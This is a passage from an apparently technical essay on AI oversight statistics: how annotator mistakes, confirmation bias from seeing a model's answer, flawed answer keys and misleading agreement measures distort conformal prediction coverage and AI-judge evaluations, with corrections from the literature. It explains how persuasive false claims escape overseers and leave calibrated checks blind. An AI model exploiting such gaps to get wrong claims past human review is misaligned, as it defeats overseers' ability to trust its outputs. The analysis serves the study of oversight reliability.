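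The comparison measures how much a proposal changes people's answers, and some of those changes may be improvements. It is still sensible for an engineer collecting calibration labels to hide the system's verdict and confidence from annotators. This is only partly possible when annotators check a model's written claims, because the text already presents those claims as true.

The medical exam study includes an accidental test of whether annotators label differently when they expect the model to be wrong. For the first 149 questions, the clinicians didn't know that the questions were especially hard for GPT-4. For the remaining 170, Recchia and colleagues told them that it got only 20% right. After the warning, the one clinician who answered all the questions agreed with GPT-4 less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The doctors who shared the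 role of second clinician showed no significant change. Recchia and colleagues didn't randomise the warning, so this is only suggestive evidence that beliefs about a model's reliability affect how people label its answers.

### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

Most annotation projects have no better reference to compare with, so they report how often annotators agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

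κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions of "true" and "false". κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and its formula does not include the true label Y.

Suppose two annotators check 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. Of the false claims, 24 repeat a popular misconception that both annotators believe, so both accept them. Both reject the other 16. Each also wrongly rejects two true claims that the other accepts. They therefore agree on 96 claims. Each accepts 82 claims, so p_e = 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.705, and κ ≈ 0.86.

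Two careful annotators label 1,000 claims, only 20 of which are false. Each independently misses 10% of the false claims and rejects 2% of the true ones. They also agree about 96% of the time, but because nearly all their labels are "true", p_e is about 0.93 and κ is only 0.42.

| | Shared misconception | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 74% | 98% |
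| Miss rate m | 60% | 10% |

By the usual conventions, the first pair's κ indicates "almost perfect" agreement and the second pair's only moderate agreement. Disagreement sets a minimum for the annotators' average error rate, as it did for the two students who checked claims for Chen and colleagues. However closely annotators agree, their error rate could still be high, because they can agree on wrong labels. The same is true of AI judges that make the same mistakes.

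The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* were similar to the first pair. The two who answered each medical exam question chose the same option on about 194 of the 319 questions (60.8%). On the 222 questions where at least one of them matched the key, they agreed on about 115 (51.8%). They therefore agreed on an answer that contradicted the key on about 79 questions, or two in five of those they agreed on. An engineer who treated agreement between two doctors as confirmation would have accepted all 79 of those answers.

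Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement in *Peerify*. They took 800 claims from reviews of machine-learning papers, such as "no ablation study is provided", and asked whether the reviewed paper supports each one. The possible labels were supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined. Two annotators trained in computer science independently labelled 300 of the claims and reached a κ of about 0.96. Labels from language models, with a person settling the models' disagreements, matched the annotators' consensus on 90.3% of the 300.

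Yet the benchmark contains two sets of such model-made labels, one based on the discussion between authors and reviewers and the other on the paper itself, and they agree on only 175 of the 800 claims. They can't both match the human consensus on 90% of the 300 audited claims, because they would then have to agree with each other on at least 240 of them. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues describe the audited labels as discussion-based in one place and paper-based in another. The proportions of the four labels fit the discussion-based set much better. For example, 13% of the audited labels are "not determined", compared with 11% in the discussion-based set and 45% in the paper-based one.

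So the high κ shows that two people applied one set of instructions in the same way, not whether a reviewer's claim is correct. That judgment seems to depend heavily on whether we consult the authors' replies or the paper.

### Mistakes and legitimate variation

Some of these disagreements are differences of judgment rather than mistakes. In *Peerify*, the model-made labels differed from the human consensus on 29 of the 300 claims. Twenty of those differences were a single step on the scale from supported through partially supported to not supported, and only three were outright reversals. If a reviewer says that a method "outperforms all baselines" and it outperforms most of them, competent people can disagree about how well the evidence supports the claim.

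The share of claims recorded as false depends heavily on how an engineer converts these borderline cases to "true" or "false". In the discussion-based set, 217 claims are supported, 310 partially supported and 189 not supported. Excluding undetermined claims, 26% are false if partial support counts as true, and 70% if it doesn't. This choice can therefore change the recorded error rate more than careless annotation can.

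Penquitt and colleagues try to record mistakes and ambiguity separately. At least 11 annotators classify each object, and ambiguous objects get another 11 answers. The object's *soft label* is the distribution of these answers. If nearly everyone chooses "car" but the original label is "truck", they count the original label as an error. If the annotators split between the two, the soft label records the split. Experts who rated a sample of objects broadly agreed with the soft labels. The average soft-label probability was between 0.74 and 0.84 for classes the experts judged clearly correct, and between 0.17 and 0.29 for classes they judged wrong.

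The method also shows how much the measured error rate depends on the standard for counting an object as missing. Experts reviewing samples of images found that the original annotations had missed between 11% and 42% of visible objects. The highest figure came from KITTI, a collection of street scenes whose makers had deliberately marked some regions as "don't care". When the count includes every object that more than half of the annotators recognised, the missing objects in KITTI amount to 57% of the number originally labelled. When it includes only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators identified with 80% confidence, they amount to 2.4%. Most of the difference comes from small or uncertain objects that the original annotators may have had good reason to leave out.

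However, vote counts can't fully separate errors from ambiguity, because eleven people can share a misconception and a split vote can come from carelessness. Even with this many annotators, the share of objects with the wrong class (3% to 4.4%) was no lower than in the original datasets (1.4% to 3.9%), and the differences weren't statistically significant.

Asking people for their reasons can reveal problems that aren't visible in their votes. One of the Lojban experts in *FindTheFlaws* objected to 18 of the 48 questions because both of the sentences offered as answers broke certain rules, so neither could be correct. The other expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking these rules makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were still clearly better. From the votes alone, this would have looked like one expert making 18 mistakes. Recchia and colleagues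 kept the questions but flagged them so other researchers could exclude them.

### Errors in the reference labels

All these error rates are measured against reference answers that people or models produced. Answer keys written by experts are among the best references available, but they also contain mistakes. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, or 30%, neither clinician matched the key. Recchia and colleagues give three possible explanations: both clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American medical practice differ. The two clinicians chose the same option on about 79 of the 97, which makes random guessing unlikely. They may have agreed because the key was faulty or practice differs, or because both followed the same wrong answer from GPT-4, which both could see.

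The 30% applies to the sampled questions, not to the whole exam key. Most of these questions are in the sample because GPT-4's answer differed from the key. A capable model's answer will often differ when the key is wrong, so selecting questions this way collects the key's errors along with the model's.

Recchia and colleagues also reviewed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Their 20 reviewers, 17 of whom had a relevant doctorate, disagreed with the question writers often enough that the team set aside seven questions, or 3.5%. This may be an underestimate, since the reviewers worked from a version of the question writer's solution, and the experiments on confirmation bias suggest that a plausible solution is hard to reject. An earlier estimate was that between 74% and 100% of the set's answers were correct. Recchia and colleagues doubt the lower figure because OpenAI's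 o3 model scored 87.7%, which would be difficult if more than 12.3% of the answers were wrong. That is reasonable as long as the model hadn't learned the mistakes in the answer key.

Errors in a reference can make annotators look better or worse than they are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false and annotators miss 40 of them, so the true miss rate m is 20%. If the reference labels the same 40 claims as true, because its makers shared the annotators' misconception, the measured miss rate is zero. If the reference instead labels all 200 correctly but also labels 40 true claims as false, and annotators correctly accept those 40, the measured miss rate is 80 out of 240, or 33%.

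The first problem is harder to detect because nothing in the data looks wrong. It is also more likely when the people who make the reference have the same training, search the same websites or read the same AI answer as the annotators. The test cases for the Python programs avoid much of this because they check whether a program produces the expected output. But people also wrote those tests, and a program with a bug that no test triggers still counts as correct.

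## How label errors change conformal coverage

Prediction sets calibrated on wrong labels often contain the true label more often than the target rate. Einbinder and colleagues reported this in 2022, in what they believed was the first analysis of conformal prediction under label noise. In the abstract, they called correcting for label noise "unnecessary except for pathological data distributions or noise sources". Their later papers were more careful. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, a short summary by Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023), limits the claim in its title to noise that spreads the labels out. The journal version by Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, has a neutral title and in its abstract claims cautious sets only "whenever the noise is dispersive and increases variability".

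Between the 2022 and journal versions, the evidence changed less than the wording. The journal version adds results on other kinds of loss and on data that arrive in sequence, but the main classification experiments are the same, and the 2022 version already included a proof that coverage can fail. For oversight, it matters whether people's errors on hard claims are harmless to coverage.

### Which label errors matter

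A label error affects coverage only if the prediction set contains one of the two labels and not the other. Let a be the share of cases where the set contains the true label Y but not the recorded label Ỹ, and b the share where it contains Ỹ but not Y. Then

true coverage = recorded coverage + a − b.

Calibration holds recorded coverage at about 1−α, so true coverage is above the target when a is larger than b. Type a errors make good sets look bad, so calibration raises the threshold and produces larger sets. The threshold ends up too low when type b errors make bad sets look good. Types a and b correspond, respectively, to the contradicting and matching label errors among accepted answers.

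Einbinder and colleagues tested this with real annotators on 10,000 images, using the majority vote as the true label. They calibrated on 2,000 images with a single annotator's labels, about 5% of them wrong, and tested the prediction sets on the other 8,000. At a 90% target, the sets contained the true label about 93% of the time. Calibrating on the majority-vote labels instead gave 90% coverage and smaller sets. For one picture of a cat, the set was {cat} when calibrated on the majority-vote labels and {cat, dog} when calibrated on the single annotator's.

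The annotator and the model mostly made different mistakes. The difference a − b is about 3 percentage points, and a + b can't exceed the 5% of images with wrong labels, so a must be roughly between 3% and 4%, and b at most about 1%.

Removing label errors should then make the prediction sets smaller. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) describes a method that reduced the label error rate in a real calibration set from 4.6% to below 0.9%. The prediction sets shrank at every calibration size tested, and coverage stayed above 90%.

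### Random relabelling

For one simple kind of noise we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose that, with probability β, an annotator replaces the true label with one drawn uniformly from all K classes (which may happen to be the true one). If the annotator keeps the true label, the set contains the recorded label whenever it contains the true one. If the annotator draws at random, a set of s labels contains the result with probability s/K, whatever the case looks like. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

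recorded coverage = (1−β) · true coverage + β · (average set size / K).

Einbinder and colleagues use this *mixture identity* as a step in one of their proofs. Take β = 0.05, ten classes and sets of 1.5 labels on average. Recorded coverage of 90% then means

true coverage = (0.90 − 0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 94%.

Their simulations were consistent with this. When there were ten classes and 5% of labels were randomly switched to a different class, a classifier that knew the real class probabilities reached about 94% true coverage, and a neural network gave similar results.

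The identity implies that true coverage exceeds recorded coverage whenever recorded coverage is greater than the average set size divided by K. Almost any useful model meets this condition, because its sets only have to do better than random sets of the same size. The gap between true and recorded coverage is smaller with fewer classes, because a random label is then more likely to land in the set. For true-or-false claims with β = 0.05 and sets of 1.2 labels on average, 90% recorded coverage means only 91.6% true coverage.

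The formal theorem in Einbinder and colleagues' journal version says that, under this noise, true coverage is at least 1−α and at most

1−α + 1/(n+1) + β(K−1)/K.

It requires the classifier to rank the labels in every case in the same order as their real probabilities. The score must also be either one minus the label's probability, as described earlier, or the *adaptive* score, which adds the label's probability to those of all the labels ranked above it. With correct rankings, a set of s labels always consists of the s most likely ones, which together have at least s/K of the probability. No real classifier ranks every case correctly, but the mixture identity shows that the lower bound holds as long as the sets beat random ones *on average*, so a classifier can get many rankings wrong without losing coverage.

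### Errors that the model shares

In another simulation, with the same ten classes and the same 5% label error rate, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled cases from the rarest class as the most common one, moving on to the next rarest class if that didn't produce enough errors. True coverage fell, but less with the adaptive score than with the simpler one.

The likely reason is that the training labels contained the same errors as the calibration labels. The model learned to label rare cases as common, so the wrong label looked like a good fit, and the prediction set often included it but not the true label. These label errors are of type b even though they are random, so randomness alone does not protect coverage if the model learns to make the same mistakes.

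An appendix to the 2022 version contains harsher tests. In one, Einbinder and colleagues changed the labels of calibration cases that the model had got wrong to the model's preferred answer. Relabelling 5% of cases this way reduced true coverage from 90% to about 85% with the simpler score and 87% with the adaptive one. They also wrote an algorithm that searched for the most damaging labels to change, which also reduced coverage to about 85%. If 5% of labels are wrong, coverage can fall by at most five points, because b can't exceed 5%.

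In this test, a case that the model got wrong receives the model's answer as its label. Einbinder and colleagues regard such noise as pathological, and unlikely without a malicious attacker. Their view is reasonable for photographs labelled by people who never see the model's answer, but much less so for written claims, because an annotator who is persuaded by the model's wrong answer will record it as the label. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment on confirmation bias, people ended up with the wrong answer in most of the cases where the model had been wrong.

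The journal version also proves that, for any label noise that changes how often each label occurs, some score gives lower true coverage when calibrated on the noisy labels than when calibrated on the correct ones. The proof builds such a score by favouring the labels that annotators record too often.

Suppose 88% of a set of true-or-false claims are true, but lenient annotators record 92% as true. Let the score be 0 for the label "true" and 1 for the label "false", regardless of the claim. With correct labels and α = 0.1, 12% of the calibration scores are 1, so the threshold is 1 and every prediction set is {true, false}, which gives 100% coverage. With the recorded labels, only 8% of the scores are 1, so given a large calibration set, the threshold is almost certain to be 0 and every prediction set is {true}. These sets contain the recorded label 92% of the time but the correct label only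 88% of the time, and they never contain the correct label for a false claim.

Nobody would choose a score that ignores the claim. Einbinder and colleagues also note that coverage drops below the target only if the noise is large enough. Smaller noise may only lower it below what correct labels would have given. Still, the result means that to show coverage is safe, we need to know both the noise and how it relates to the model's scores.

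### Coverage within one class

Sesia and colleagues give a formula for that relationship under class-conditional calibration. Let τ̂ be the threshold for the label "false". About 90% of the calibration claims recorded as false have a score for "false" at or below τ̂.

Define two distributions of that score:

- F(t) is the share of *truly* false claims whose score for "false" is at most t.
- F̃(t) is the same share among claims *recorded* as false.

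Their difference, Δ(t) = F(t) − F̃(t), is the *coverage inflation factor*. The theorem is

P("false" is in the set | the claim is false) ≥ 1−α + E[Δ(τ̂)],

where E averages over the random data, including the calibration set. If no scores are tied, coverage can exceed the right-hand side by at most 1/(n_F+1), where n_F is the number of calibration claims recorded as false. The same holds for any other class.

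Calibration sets the threshold high enough for 90% of the claims recorded as false, but we want to know the share of truly false claims it is high enough for. Δ is the difference between these two shares. The theorem needs no assumption about how annotators make errors, only that the cases, with their true and recorded labels, are independent draws from one distribution. With many calibration claims, its bound is almost an equality, so if Δ is negative, actual coverage is below the target.

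For random label error, Sesia and colleagues show that Δ is never negative, provided the model tends to give lower scores for "false" to false claims than to true ones. The claims recorded as false include some true claims that annotators wrongly rejected. These tend to have higher scores for "false", so they raise the threshold, and the truly false claims get more than 90% coverage. Sesia and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to check the condition on the scores in practice, since it concerns true labels that nobody has.

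Random misses do not change the coverage of false claims. Suppose annotators accept 40% of false claims at random and never reject a true one. The claims they record as false are then a random sample of all false claims, so F and F̃ are equal and coverage stays at 90%. The only effect is that the engineer has fewer calibration cases for that class.

### When overseers miss the most persuasive claims

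The outcome is very different if overseers miss false claims systematically. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false. Overseers accept the 40 most persuasive false claims, catch the other 60, and never reject a true claim. The engineer sets a separate threshold for each label, with a target of 90% coverage.

The threshold for "false" comes only from claims like the 60 that overseers catch, so it covers 90% of those. The other 40 look true to the overseers. We assume that the model also classifies most of them as true, so only 20% of their sets contain "false". We also assume that true claims keep 90% coverage.

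| Claims | Number | Recorded label | Sets containing the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 900 | true | 810 (90%) |
| False, caught by overseers | 60 | false | 54 (90%) |
| False, missed by overseers | 40 | true | 8 (20%) |
| All false claims | 100 | | 62 (62%) |
| All claims | 1,000 | | 872 (87%) |

Coverage of false claims is 62%, so the inflation factor Δ for this class is 0.62 − 0.90 = −0.28. Measured against the recorded labels, coverage would still be 90% for both classes.

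The assumption about true claims matters little. The 40 missed claims are 4% of the 940 recorded as true, so whatever their sets contain, coverage of the claims that are actually true must lie between 89.6% and 94%. If that coverage is exactly 90%, 36 of the 40 missed claims have "true" in their sets. Eight have "false", so at least 28 get the set {true}. A system that published every claim with that set would publish most of the persuasive falsehoods.

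This barely shows in marginal coverage, which is about 87%, only 3 points below the target. With 99 calibration cases, an ordinary unlucky draw can lower coverage by that much, so an engineer who somehow measured true marginal coverage might reasonably attribute the shortfall to chance. Collecting more labels from the same overseers wouldn't help, because it would make the threshold a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

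The 20% figure is the important assumption. In general, if overseers miss a share m of false claims, and c is the share of those missed claims whose sets contain "false", coverage of false claims is

(1−m)(1−α) + m·c.

If the model's scores depended on something unrelated to what persuades people, such as whether a calculation in the claim can be reproduced, c might be close to 90% and the overseers' misses would do no harm. If the model rates the same false claims as likely true that people find convincing, c is low. With the clinicians' 56% miss rate on medical exam answers and c still at 20%, coverage of false claims would be about 51%. An engineer can't estimate c from the calibration labels, because the overseers labeled all the missed claims as true.

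### Adding random labels on purpose

Random label errors enlarge the sets, so an engineer could add some deliberately as a safety margin. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical treatments. Nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a given patient, so the method calibrates on an algorithm's estimates. If these estimates fit the scores better than the truly best treatments would, the threshold is too low. The method therefore replaces a randomly chosen share r of the labels with treatments drawn uniformly at random.

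In a simulation with four treatments, some patients had two equally good options. With one algorithm, setting r = 0.1 raised the share of patients whose set contained every best treatment from 82% to 93%, while the average set grew only from 1.49 to 1.63 treatments. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that a large enough r restores coverage if random labels tend to fit worse than both the estimated and the truly best ones. But the r needed depends on the true labels, so they can't calculate it.

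This would make the sets much less useful when false claims are rare. Suppose the engineer gives a random 10% of the 1,000 claims a random label. About 47 of the 940 claims recorded as true become "false", and about 57 of the original 60 false claims keep that label. To cover 90% of these 104 claims, the sets must include "false" for at least 37 of the 47 relabeled claims, or 78%. Those 47 are a random sample of the claims that overseers accept, so at least 78% of all accepted claims would get sets containing "false", and at most 22% could get a set containing only "true".

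### Labels that arrive one at a time

If a deployed system keeps receiving labels, the engineer can use them to keep adjusting the threshold. *Adaptive conformal inference*, a method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, raises the threshold by η(1−α) if the latest prediction set missed the recorded label and lowers it by ηα otherwise, where η is a step size. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005.

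The scores lie between 0 and 1. Once the threshold passes 1, every set contains all the labels and the threshold can only fall. Below 0, every set is empty and the threshold can only rise. The rises and falls must therefore balance in the long run, which requires nine hits for every miss. This is true for any sequence of cases, even if their distribution changes, so exchangeability isn't needed. But a hit means that the set contains the recorded label, so the guarantee is again about agreement with the recorded labels.

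Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, study this method under the random relabelling described above. They show that the difference between true coverage and the target doesn't shrink to zero as cases accumulate. Apart from terms that do vanish, true coverage can exceed the target by up to

(β/(1−β)) · ((1−α) − average set size / K),

which is what the mixture identity gives when recorded coverage is 1−α. They tested it with an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, with a 90% target. The table gives averages over four types of score, and the second column applies the formula to the set sizes they measured.

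| Labels replaced at random | Excess coverage by the formula | Excess coverage measured | Average set size | Average set size with corrected feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1 points | 3.9 points | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 7.6 points | 7.1 points | 21.8 | 8.8 |
| 15% | 9.4 points | 8.0 points | 37.0 | 9.4 |

The sets grow so fast because 15% of the labels have been replaced with random ones. Sets that contained every true label would still have a recorded coverage of only about 85%, plus whatever random labels happened to fall in them. To reach 90%, the sets must include a third of the random labels, which requires about a third of all the classes. Sets that large almost always contain the right answer but are of little use.

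The last column shows the effect of Xi and colleagues' correction, which changes the feedback that the threshold responds to. Instead of counting each miss as 1 and each hit as 0, it uses

(recorded miss − β · (1 − set size / K)) / (1−β).

For a set of 8 labels out of 100 and β = 0.05, a recorded miss counts as about 1.004 and a recorded hit as about −0.048. Neither value makes sense for a single case, but on average the values equal the true miss rate. In the table's experiments, the correction brought coverage to within about half a percentage point of the target.

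The individual errors in this feedback have a mean of zero, so they average out. Xi and colleagues prove that the remaining coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T cases, which means that 100 times as many cases leave a tenth of the error. Their proof assumes that the noise is uniform and that β is known. (The same inversion can repair a threshold set on a fixed calibration set.)

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a constant bias. Suppose the overseers who miss the 40 most persuasive claims in every 1,000 supply the online labels, and the system updates separate thresholds for cases recorded as true and cases recorded as false. The recorded miss rate settles at 10%, while the true miss rate stays near 12.8%. In a simple random sample, chance variation in a 10% miss rate falls from about 1 percentage point after 1,000 cases to 0.1 points after 100,000, but the bias stays at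 2.8 points.

Numerical labels, such as ratings or measurements, show a similar contrast, though zero-mean noise in the labels doesn't produce zero-mean errors in the feedback. Noise in either direction can push a recorded value out of an interval that contains the true one, so it usually makes the intervals wider than necessary. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports that when a model was trained on clean data and calibrated on noisy labels, its intervals were much too wide and covered the true values too often. In an online test, Einbinder and colleagues added zero-mean noise to the distance recorded for each pixel of a scene, and the share of true distances outside the intervals stayed within the target.

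In simulations where noise only ever increased the recorded value, coverage of the true values fell below 90% if the model had also been trained on the inflated values, but not if its training data were clean. If annotators always overestimate how long a job takes by two hours, for example, a model trained on their estimates will too, so its predictions match the labels well and calibration produces narrow intervals centred two hours too high. A model trained on accurate times predicts two hours less than the annotators do, and calibration widens its intervals to cover the difference. Language models often learn from ratings by the same kinds of people who later label their outputs, so the first situation is probably more common in oversight.

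## Correcting the calibration when label error rates are known or estimated

An engineer who knows how often annotators make mistakes can adjust the threshold to allow for them. The simplest correction needs only an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, but it often makes the prediction sets too large to be useful. Corrections that use more detailed error rates give smaller sets, but they assume that annotators are equally likely to err on every case with the same true label.

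### A limit on the share of wrong labels

Suppose the engineer knows only that at most a share ε of the labels are wrong. True coverage is then at least recorded coverage minus ε, as in the previous section. To guarantee coverage of 1 − α for true labels, the engineer calibrates with a target error rate of α − ε.

This is a case of a more general result. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that when calibration cases and new cases come from different distributions, the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of *total variation distances* between them. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, define this distance as the smallest probability that two draws differ, one from each distribution, if we may pair the draws however we like. If we pair each case's true label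 with its recorded label, they differ as often as the labels are wrong, so the distance can't exceed the label error rate. Einbinder and colleagues derive a nearly identical correction, with ε·n/(n+1) in place of ε. (Their 2022 version prints it with a plus sign, which would loosen the target instead of tightening it.)

With 500 calibration claims and α = 0.1, the usual threshold is the 451st smallest score. If up to 5% of labels may be wrong, the target error rate drops to 5% and the threshold moves to the 476th score. If up to 10% may be wrong, the target drops to zero and the threshold would be the 501st score, which doesn't exist, so every prediction set has to contain every label.

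Label error rates on hard claims easily exceed that limit. The clinicians who judged GPT-4's medical exam answers gave the wrong verdict on 94 of 222, or 42%, so this correction couldn't support a target error rate below 42%. Under the earlier worst-case bound for accepted answers, if the system accepts half of its cases, wrong labels on 5% of all cases are enough to account for an entire 10% error target.

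The correction also gives more coverage than needed when the errors are harmless. Suppose annotators replace 5% of labels with random ones from ten classes, which makes 4.5% of labels wrong. An engineer who wants 90% true coverage adds the 4.5% and calibrates for 94.5% coverage of the recorded labels. If the sets then average two labels, the mixture identity from the previous section gives a true coverage of about 98%.

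*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes total variation distance as impractical to estimate without knowing the distributions' densities. This matters less for label errors, because an upper limit on the share of wrong labels is enough, and an expert audit can provide one.

### A known uniform error rate

If annotators replace a known share β of labels with uniformly random ones, the engineer can solve the mixture identity for true coverage. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, do this at each candidate threshold:

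estimated true coverage = (recorded coverage − β · average set size / K) / (1−β),

and then take the smallest threshold at which the estimate reaches 1−α. With ten classes, β = 0.2 and sets of 1.1 labels on average, 90% true coverage corresponds to only 74% recorded coverage, so the threshold is much lower than in ordinary calibration.

Because the estimate comes from a limited sample, the engineer has to aim for an estimated coverage of 1−α+Δ, where Δ is a safety margin, to guarantee coverage of 1−α. The margins in earlier work by Sesia and colleagues and by Jase Clarkson and colleagues allow for any known pattern of confusion between classes. Those methods estimate how the scores are distributed within each recorded class, so the margins grow with the number of classes and depend on how many calibration cases the rare classes have. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes,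 so 25,000 calibration images provide only about 25 per class. At β = 0.2, the two margins are 47 and 18 percentage points. Adding either to the 90% target gives more than 100%, so every set has to contain all 1,000 classes.

Penso and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that uniform errors require only two estimates at each threshold, recorded coverage and average set size. Both come from all n calibration cases together, however many classes there are. Their margin is

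Δ = √(ln(4/δ) / (2n)) · (1+β)/(1−β),

and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets. With δ = 0.001, the margin for ImageNet is 1.9 points.

The table shows average set sizes from their tests with the adaptive score, a 90% target and β = 0.2.

| Image collection | Classes | Correct labels | Errors ignored | Sesia and colleagues, with margin | Penso and colleagues, with margin | Corrected, no margin |
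|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 100 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14.9 | 99.7 | 200 | 22.6 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16.6 | 502.6 | 1,000 | 20.9 | 16.7 |

The correction without a margin has no finite-sample guarantee, but it gave between 89.4% and 90.1% true coverage. This suggests that all the margins are larger than necessary, as Penso and colleagues acknowledge. Their margin is still large for small calibration sets. With 500 claims, β = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it is 7.3 points, and 6.6 of those would remain even if no labels were wrong.

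When software adds label errors on purpose, their uniform rate is known exactly. In *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025), people randomise their own labels before sending them to a company they don't trust. The company knows the error rate because the procedure sets it, and the errors can't depend on the case.

The uniform correction is less reliable on human errors. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, applied it to CIFAR-10N, which contains crd workers' labels for the CIFAR-10 images. He set β to about 10% for majority votes of three workers and about 20% for single workers. The correction made the prediction sets smaller in seven of eight comparisons, and coverage ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%, compared with 91.2% to 96.5% when he ignored the errors. The lowest figure, for the majority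 votes, is below the 90% target.

The set sizes show that these errors aren't uniform. With single workers' labels and no correction, the sets contained about two of the ten classes. If a fifth of the labels had been uniformly random, sets that small could have contained at most about 84% of the recorded labels, but ordinary calibration makes them contain about 90%. The workers' wrong labels must often have been classes that the model also scored as likely.

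### A known or estimated confusion matrix

The method of Sesia and colleagues allows some mistakes to be more common than others, and it guarantees coverage within each true class. It needs to know what share of each recorded class really belongs to each true class. An engineer can calculate this from the annotators' confusion matrix and how common each class is. For the label "false" the method works like this:

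1. Split the calibration claims into those recorded as false and those recorded as true.
2. At each candidate threshold, find the share of claims in each group whose sets would include "false".
3. Each group is a mixture of truly false and truly true claims in known proportions, so solve two equations for the share of *truly* false claims whose sets would include "false".
4. Subtract the share found for claims recorded as false. This estimates the coverage inflation factor Δ(t) from the previous section.
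5. Take the smallest threshold that covers at least 1−α of the claims recorded as false, minus the estimated inflation, plus a safety margin.

Suppose that 10% of the claims recorded as false are really true, and 5% of those recorded as true are really false. At some threshold, the sets include "false" for 84% of the first group and 33% of the second. If F and G are the shares for truly false and truly true claims, then

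0.84 = 0.90·F + 0.10·G and 0.33 = 0.05·F + 0.95·G,

which gives F = 0.90 and G = 0.30. This threshold already covers 90% of truly false claims, although it covers only 84% of those recorded as false. Ordinary calibration would raise it until the second figure reached 90%.

The safety margin can cancel this gain. Under Sesia and colleagues' formula, the margin is about 3.5 points if annotators recorded 1,000 claims as false. If they recorded only 100, it is about 10 points, more than the 6 points saved. Sesia and colleagues therefore also offer an optimistic version, which uses the lower of the corrected and ordinary thresholds. This version is safe only if the label errors raise coverage.

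If the error rates are unknown, the engineer can estimate them with a small set of correctly labelled cases. A classifier predicts labels for these cases and for a larger set that has only the recorded labels. The engineer counts how often it predicts each class for each true label in the first set, and for each recorded label in the second. By comparing the two tables, the engineer estimates what share of each recorded class belongs to each true class. There may be too few correctly labelled cases to calibrate on them directly with a separate threshold for every class.

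Sesia and colleagues offer two ways to use these estimates. The first treats them as exact. The second computes a confidence region for them and sets the threshold cautiously enough to keep the coverage guarantee. In simulations, the first method performed almost as well as if the true error rates had been known, though it has no proven coverage guarantee. The second gave much smaller prediction sets than ordinary calibration only when many correctly labelled cases were available.

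They also tested the method on CIFAR-10H, the image collection that Einbinder and colleagues used. They drew one annotator's label at random for each image, and 95.4% of these labels were correct. For simplicity, they treated the errors as uniform, with β = 0.051, and aimed for 90% marginal coverage. Ordinary calibration was too conservative, while the corrected sets were smaller and still reached the target. The corrected sets shrank further as the calibration set grew from 500 to 9,500 images. Estimating β from a separate set of images also worked. Class-conditional coverage required more data before the correction helped much, because each of the ten thresholds uses only about a tenth of the labels.

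### When errors depend on the case

The corrections for uniform errors and for known confusion matrices both require label errors to be random, with probabilities that depend only on the true label. Penso and colleagues describe errors that depend on the case's features as a more general problem that their method doesn't cover.

Errors on hard claims usually do depend on such features, and a single miss rate averages over persuasive false claims and false claims that a quick search would refute.

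Even an exact confusion matrix doesn't help here. Take the earlier example in which 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and overseers accept the 40 most persuasive of these but never reject a true claim. Suppose the engineer knows the exact rates, m = 40% and f = 0. Every claim recorded as false is false, so the method of Sesia and colleagues treats those 60 claims as a fair sample of all 100. It estimates the inflation factor as zero and leaves the threshold unchanged, apart from the safety margin. The sets still contain the right label for only 62% of false claims.

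### Reusing error rates on a different system

The same problem affects estimates of how often a system is right. The standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If annotators or an AI judge record a share p of answers as correct, the *Rogan–Gladen estimate* of the share that really are correct is

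(p − m₀) / (1 − m₀ − f₀),

where m₀ and f₀ are the miss and false-alarm rates measured on some calibration sample. This is the miss-rate formula rewritten for correct answers instead of false ones.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out what happens when the calibration rates don't fit the system under test. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and AI judges that read the record of those steps, called a trajectory. Let θ be an agent's true success rate, and let m* and f* be the judge's actual error rates on that agent's work. The judge then records a share p = θ(1−f*) + (1−θ)m* as successes. Putting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula and subtracting θ gives the *transport bias*:

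B = [θ(f₀ − f*) + (1−θ)(m* − m₀)] / (1 − m₀ − f₀).

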